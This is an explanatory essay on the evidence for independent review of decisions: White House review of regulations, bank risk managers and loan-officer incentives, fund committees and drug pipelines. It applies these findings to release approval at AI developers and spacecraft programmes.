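The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews rules written by agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. President Reagan gave it this role in 1981, and President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 limited it to "significant" rules, including those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. Agencies normally cannot publish such a rule until OIRA finishes its review. In February 2025 President Trump extended this review to independent regulators, which earlier presidents had left out.

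Agencies tell OIRA which of their planned rules they consider significant, but OIRA can require review of a rule that an agency did not consider significant, a power the pathogen review group lacked. OIRA can also return a rule to the agency for more work, and disputes they cannot resolve go to the President or Vice President.

For the most expensive rules, agencies must also submit an analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives. Several studies have asked whether OIRA's review made the rules or the analyses better:

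- Scott Farrow (2000), in *Improving Regulatory Performance*, looked at the cost per life saved of rules meant to protect people. He found little evidence that White House review had made the rules more cost-effective, though it may have helped to block some very expensive proposals.
- Robert Hahn and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing Regulatory Impact Analyses*, checked the analyses for 48 major rules from 1996 to 1999 against a list of basic requirements. Agencies had calculated net benefits, meaning benefits minus costs, for only 29% of the rules.
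- Hahn and Patrick Dudley (2007), in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, scored 74 EPA analyses from the Reagan, first Bush and Clinton administrations. Many lacked basic information, and quality showed no clear improvement over time.
- Jerry Ellig and Rosemarie Fike (2016), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, used expert scores for 130 major rules proposed from 2008 to 2013. Longer review by OIRA went with better analysis.

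The two studies led by Hahn show that OIRA let through many poor analyses. Its review may still have had an effect, because the analyses might have been worse if agencies had not expected anyone to read them. Ellig and Fike's result is more encouraging, but it comes from comparing rules that may have differed in other ways.

### Harder rules get longer review

OIRA spends more time reviewing rules that are complicated, expensive or disputed, and this can hide a real benefit of long review. Suppose that simple rules arrive with analyses worth 60 points out of 100 and difficult rules with analyses worth 45, and that only the difficult rules get a long review, which adds 10 points. The difficult rules will then score 55, still below the simple ones, so long review will appear to make analysis worse.

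The bias can also work in the opposite direction. An agency may put its best economists on an expensive rule because it expects opposition, and OIRA may review that rule for longer because it is expensive. The analysis would then be good before OIRA saw it, and Ellig and Fike's result could appear even if review added nothing. Controlling for a rule's cost and subject helps, but researchers cannot easily measure how difficult or contentious a rule was.

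Comparing centrally reviewed weapon programmes with those the services control would also make central review look unfairly bad, because since 2016 the Secretary of Defense has been able to keep decisions about troubled programmes. A better test would compare cases that received more or less review for reasons unrelated to the cases themselves. OIRA's workload might make this possible, because agencies rush to finish rules at the end of a presidency and leave reviewers less time for each. Economists have found cleaner comparisons in bank lending.

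### Delay and political influence

Executive Order 12866 gives OIRA 90 days for most reviews. The White House can add 30 days, and the agency's head can ask for an extension with no fixed limit. Critics such as Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor and former EPA official, have said OIRA can get around the deadline by pressing an agency to request an extension. A 2013 report by Curtis Copeland for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies government procedure, found that reviews averaged about 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Some agency officials told Copeland they had been asked to hold back controversial rules until after the 2012 election.

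A rule on silica dust, which causes lung disease in construction and factory workers, spent about two and a half years at OIRA before the Labor Department could propose it in 2013. The department issued the final version in 2016 and estimated that it would eventually save more than 600 lives a year. Even if that estimate was several times too high, the delay mattered far more than the reviewers' salaries.

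Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defended it in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs: Myths and Realities* (2013). He argued that much of its work is collecting comments from other departments, and that their unanswered questions cause many of the delays. An agency that regulates power stations may know much less than the Energy Department about how its rule would affect the electricity supply. This is a reason to consult other departments, but they can comment without having the power to hold up a rule indefinitely.

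The argument from democracy is stronger. Voters elect the President but not the head of the EPA, so it is reasonable for the White House to influence rules that cost billions of dollars. In September 2011 President Obama asked the EPA to withdraw a stricter limit on ozone, a lung-damaging pollutant, and OIRA returned the draft the same day. Obama announced the decision himself and gave the burden on a recovering economy as a reason, so people who disagreed knew whom to blame. Nobody took similar responsibility for the months the silica rule was delayed.

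## Bank loans, mutual funds and drug trials: measured effects of a separate decision-maker

Banks make thousands of similar lending decisions and find out within a few years which borrowers stopped paying. Fund managers and drug companies also make many comparable choices with visible results, so economists can estimate how much it matters who decides in all three fields. In the clearest estimate, from one European bank, review by a separate decision-maker cut defaults on borderline mortgages by more than half. But records from other banks show that moving decisions up the hierarchy can lose information and make lending worse.

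### A rule that sent some mortgages to a second department

In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications that a bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. Its risk managers received a fixed salary, worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. If too many loans went bad, the bank blamed the risk managers, not the loan officers.

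A loan officer entered the applicant's details into a computer, which calculated a credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. If these were good enough, the loan officer could approve the loan alone. Otherwise a risk manager also had to approve it, and usually answered within a day or two. The bank rejected the worst-rated applications, fewer than 1% of the total, without further review. Loan officers therefore did not choose which cases to refer, although they supplied the numbers the rule used.

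Of the loans that needed a risk manager's approval, 3.18% defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of the others. This comparison is biased against the review because the rule deliberately sent riskier applications to the risk managers. The same selection bias makes long White House reviews of regulations hard to judge.

Berg dealt with this by comparing applications just on either side of the cut-off. These applicants are much alike, so a sudden change in defaults at that point probably comes from the review. The bank also moved the cut-off in May 2009, so Berg could compare the same kinds of borrower before and after they needed review. The table covers loans worth 90% to 100% of the property's value. A rating of 1 was the best, and from May 2009 these loans needed a risk manager's approval if they were rated 6 or worse.

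| Date of application | Defaults, rating 5 | Defaults, rating 6 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 to April 2009 | 9.36% (loan officer alone) | 14.15% (loan officer alone) |
| May 2009 to September 2011 | 4.36% (loan officer alone) | 2.54% (risk manager must approve) |

When loan officers decided alone, borrowers with a rating of 6 defaulted more often than those with the better rating of 5. Once risk managers had to approve loans to the rating 6 group, that group defaulted less often than the rating 5 group. Default rates fell in both groups, probably in large part because the economy was recovering. If the rate in the rating 6 group had fallen only in proportion to the rate in the rating 5 group, about 6.6% of its loans would have defaulted. The actual rate was 2.54%, about 61% lower.

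The full analysis gives similar results. Among all loans that became subject to review in May 2009, the odds of default fell by almost 60% relative to other loans. At the cut-off between ratings 5 and 6, review reduced the odds by 66%, which lowered the default rate by about 2.8 percentage points from 4.36%. Berg's 2015 published version also reports a fall of more than 50%.

These estimates have some weaknesses. The ratings came in whole grades, so borrowers on either side of the cutoff were less alike than they would have been with a finer score. Loan officers could also change an applicant's details to avoid review. When Berg allowed for this by using the details they had entered first, the estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points but became less certain statistically. The results apply mainly to borderline loans, so they are little help in judging whether reviewing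 the safest applicants would have been worthwhile.

### Good borrowers refused

Of the applications that needed a risk manager's review, 28% ended in a loan, compared with 43% of the others. The two groups of applicants differed, and some people turned down the bank's offer, so the gap does not measure how many loans the risk managers stopped. The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw.

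To judge whether the refusals made sense, Berg estimated how often the refused applicants would have defaulted, assuming that review halved defaults and reduced lending by a third. If 5% of a group would have defaulted without review, his formula implies a default rate of 2.5% for borrowers and 10% for those refused. He gives 15% for the refused group, which does not follow from the formula but would be right if the risk managers had refused one applicant in five, which is roughly the share they did refuse.

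On either figure, most of the refused applicants would have kept up their payments for at least two years. The bank turned away six to nine such applicants for each default it prevented. Refusing them could still be profitable because the bank earned a margin of only about 1% a year. For loans that needed review, it expected to recover about 69% of the money after a default, so lending to the refused group would have lost it roughly 1.5% to 2.3% a year.

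That calculation assumes that refusals produced the whole improvement. If loan officers also prepared better applications because they knew a risk manager would read them, the refused applicants were safer than the calculation implies, and refusing some of them may have lost the bank money.

In *Session on “Risk Management”*, a set of comments on the study, DeYoung (2014) asked how the new rule had affected the bank's earnings and growth, and why the bank had introduced it only in a downturn, when defaults were very high. Perhaps the rule would not have been efficient during an expansion, when there were fewer bad applications to catch.

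### Why the review worked

Berg thinks review worked because loan officers and risk managers had opposing incentives. A loan officer who wants to lend has little reason to mention the cost of repairing an old house, but a risk manager has good reason to ask about it. The risk manager's role resembles that of the "devil's advocate" the Catholic Church used to appoint to argue against making someone a saint. In one case, the risk manager turned down a couple, both 45, who had applied to buy a house that needed work. They had two car loans and no savings to put towards the purchase, and nobody had budgeted for the repairs.

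Risk managers could also be generous. A younger couple on fixed-term contracts had no savings either, but the risk manager asked for their CVs, saw top grades and internships at well-known firms, and approved a €500,000 loan.

In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg emphasised that a devil's advocate does not know more than the people making the proposal. He argued that the advocate's mere presence makes the supporters of candidates for sainthood behave, so candidates rarely fail. This would fit the high approval rate at the bank.

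The evidence that opposing incentives caused the fall in defaults is less direct than the evidence that defaults fell. Berg found that review helped experienced and inexperienced loan officers about equally, and took this as evidence that the risk managers' experience was not the cause. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference, and comparing loan officers with one another does not show whether risk managers were better judges. The bank also had no risk managers who were paid by volume, so it is hard to separate the effect of opposing incentives from the effect of having a second person review the loan.

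The bank could instead have changed how it paid its loan officers. DeYoung defended the division of labour, arguing that retail lending depends on selling, so it is efficient to reward some people for selling and pay others to catch the mistakes. An AI company or a space programme could make the same argument for letting its engineers push hard for a launch, as long as the people who can refuse it are rewarded differently.

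A rule that uses a number to decide which cases need referral also needs protection from the people who supply the number. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, examined lending that depended solely on numbers entered by loan officers. Officers with volume targets entered applications repeatedly until they passed the cut-off, and loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default. Another account of this research, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. A reviewer who can see the first entry as well as the last can detect much of this. The same precaution would help with nuclear launches, where the sponsoring agency's own risk estimate can determine whether the White House must approve.

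### What senior approvers leave out

A risk manager in another city can read an income statement as well as a loan officer can, but may find it harder to use the loan officer's impression of the applicant. Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, measured this difference in the files of 424 corporate loan applicants at a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. A loan officer collected objective information, such as audited profits, and subjectively graded things such as the quality of the firm's management. Depending on the applicant, either the loan officer or someone up to several levels higher made the final decision.

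Higher-level approvers gave less weight to the subjective grades and more to the objective figures when deciding how much to lend. The mix of firms they handled does not fully explain this. The bank's manual assigned applications to levels by set rules, so Liberti and Mian could control for the characteristics that the rules used. They also compared firms assessed by the same loan officer but approved at different levels.

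The change occurred abruptly between the second and third levels, and only when the approver worked in a different region from the loan officer, so seniority may matter less than distance. Approvers also discounted subjective grades less when they came from more experienced loan officers, perhaps because the approvers had dealt with those officers often enough to know how to interpret their grades. A release committee could get some of the same benefit by regularly questioning a unit's engineers instead of only reading their managers' summary before a launch.

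This study does not show that senior approvers made worse decisions, because ignoring a distant officer's impressions may be sensible if the officer wants to make the loan. Stronger evidence of harm comes from India, where *How organizational hierarchy affects information production* followed a reorganisation of roughly 2,000 bank branches between 1999 and 2006. Branches that became more hierarchical produced less of the information that is hard to write down and made more standardised loans. Similar loans had poorer repayment and lower returns in those branches. Hierarchy did better where corruption was common.

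The Indian result is a serious counterexample to the idea that an extra layer makes approvals safer. It and the European result may both hold if the effect depends on the reviewer's job. Berg's risk managers had a reason to look for faults, handled fairly standard mortgages, and always dealt with the same branches. The Indian reorganisation added managers above the existing staff, which could mean that information had to travel further without anyone gaining an interest in refusing loans. The corruption finding fits this explanation, since hierarchy was more useful where local staff had worse motives. But the studies covered different countries and loans, and neither tested the explanation directly.

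### Reporting bad news before a successor finds it

People in an operating unit can also keep information from leaving it. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina who managed its relationships with smaller businesses. Each month the officers rated every firm's risk from 1 (safest) to 5. A poor rating could reflect badly on the officer, who had recommended the loan and was supposed to keep the firm in good shape, so officers had a reason to hide trouble.

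The bank's policy recommended that officers hand a firm to a colleague after three years. During the first two years, officers' ratings grew more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same firms and became worse at predicting default. As the handover approached, officers became more honest. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1 at the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely by the end of the third.

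The threat of replacement seems to have been enough to produce the improvement, which also appeared among officers who ended up keeping their firms. It did not appear in a separate risk rating that a computer produced without the officer's judgement. Hertzberg and colleagues also found that an officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as great. The successor lost nothing by reporting a problem within six months of taking over.

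This suggests that an operating unit's safety reports become more reliable when someone with no stake in them will soon examine the same system. A review body could do this examination even if it never vetoed anything. An added layer of approval would move the decision away from the people with the most knowledge, whereas this kind of review could leave it with them.

However, successors can discipline their predecessors only if they can find the problem and show who caused it. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, note that when information is hard to verify, a bank cannot tell whether to blame the old officer or the new one, so both may make less effort. A team that inherits an AI model or a spacecraft could face the same difficulty if the earlier team kept poor records of its tests. Fear of exposure also has less effect on people with little left to prove.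 Among the oldest quarter of officers in Argentina, the prospect of rotation made no difference to reporting.

### Committees that buy shares

Unlike the lending studies, *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance* (Csaszar, 2012) directly tests Sah and Stiglitz's prediction that requiring more people to agree reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. It uses more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Here, a false approval is buying a share that does badly, and a false refusal is passing over one that does well.

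As the theory predicted, funds that required more agreement made fewer false approvals and more false refusals, and bought fewer shares overall. This confirmation is useful because real fund managers talk to one another and read the same research instead of judging independently. But nobody assigned the funds their structures at random. Cautious managers may prefer both committees and cautious investments, so this is weaker evidence of a causal effect than the mortgage cut-off provides.

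Fewer false approvals do not necessarily mean better results. Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* describes a later study in which teams whose members were more equal earned higher annual returns than hierarchical ones. The study does not isolate the effect of central approval, because an equal team may still need everyone's consent before it buys anything. A fund can also lose about as much by missing a good share as by buying a bad one, whereas a laboratory that lets a pathogen escape does far more harm than one that postpones an experiment.

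### Drug companies with only one product

A unit with no other projects finds it hardest to stop one. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein compared large, established drug companies with smaller ones that had not yet developed a successful drug. They followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe for people, Phase II trials check for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients.

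The smaller companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their drugs had much less promising Phase II results and were less likely to reach Phase III. These companies had probably advanced weak candidates that a larger company would have dropped.

The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves, which suggests that it wasn't caused by companies short of money gambling to avoid bankruptcy. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to give up their only viable drug, even when stopping would have been better for shareholders. Stopping the drug at a single-product company may leave its managers with no company to run, whereas a manager at a company with several drugs in development can move to another project.

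Small companies might also have started with less promising compounds or tested them differently. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, warns that success rates alone can mislead because companies choose which compounds to put into trials for commercial as well as scientific reasons. That is reasonable, but it does not easily explain why having more cash made the pattern stronger.

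The finding matters for operating units that seem able to succeed only if one release goes ahead, like the NASA programme behind Starliner. Giving such a unit more money or time may not make it more willing to stop, because it would still have no other project to turn to. The organisation can guarantee the staff other work, or give the decision to someone whose job doesn't depend on the release. The drug study supports both remedies about equally, since the larger companies had other projects and also had managers who oversaw more than one.

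### Rare and severe harms

The findings about people are the most likely to apply elsewhere. Engineers and programme managers also have careers to protect and know things that are hard to put in a report. A reviewer with different rewards should therefore help in other fields, though a distant reviewer is likely to miss some of what the unit knows. The size of the effects may not carry over. A risk department halved mortgage defaults, but this is not evidence that a release committee would halve the risk of a disaster.

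When failures are rare, it is hard to check whether a second approval reduces them. If a second approval cut the failure rate from 4% to 2%, a study with the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would need about 1,100 cases with the second approval and 1,100 without it. If it cut the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the study would need about 47,000 cases of each kind, far more than the 135 flights NASA made with the space shuttle.

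A shortage of past disasters also makes it harder to decide which releases to refer for senior review. The bank could sort applicants by risk because it had seen many borrowers default, but an AI developer has no comparable record of catastrophes caused by its models. Any cut-off for referral therefore has to rest on test results and arguments about what they mean.

Mortgage losses are also fairly similar in size. A default usually costs the bank part of one loan, so preventing half the defaults prevents roughly half the losses. This may not hold when one failure can do much more harm than all the others combined. Suppose that of 100 bad releases, 99 do one unit of harm each and one does 10,000. A reviewer who stops 50 of the small ones but misses the large one halves the number of failures but reduces total harm by only about 0.5%. Counting false approvals would therefore greatly overstate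 how much harm the reviewer prevented.

Feedback on high-risk releases is also slow. The bank could see within two years whether its new rule was working and change it if necessary. But a weakness in a spacecraft may do no damage for dozens of flights, and people may discover a dangerous use for an AI model long after a committee has approved it. Refused releases provide even less feedback. Berg could estimate how refused borrowers would have behaved only because he had thousands of similar cases for comparison.

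The closest evidence on large losses comes from the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. *Stronger Risk Controls Lower Risk*, a study of American bank holding companies, found that those with stronger internal risk controls held fewer risky mortgage securities and trading assets. This suggests that an internal control function can restrain a whole organisation as well as individual loan officers. But the banks all faced the same crisis, so their results are closer to one test than to hundreds. Careful banks may also have chosen both strong controls and safer investments.

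An organisation that makes high-risk releases could use Berg's method on failures that happen more often than disasters, such as safeguards that testers defeat after launch or faults that force a withdrawal. It would need a fixed referral rule, records of both the first and final risk estimates, and enough cases just above and just below the referral threshold. Within a few years, the organisation could tell from the results whether review reduces ordinary mistakes. Whether review also prevents catastrophes would depend on how closely the two kinds of failure share causes, which the organisation would have to investigate case by case.
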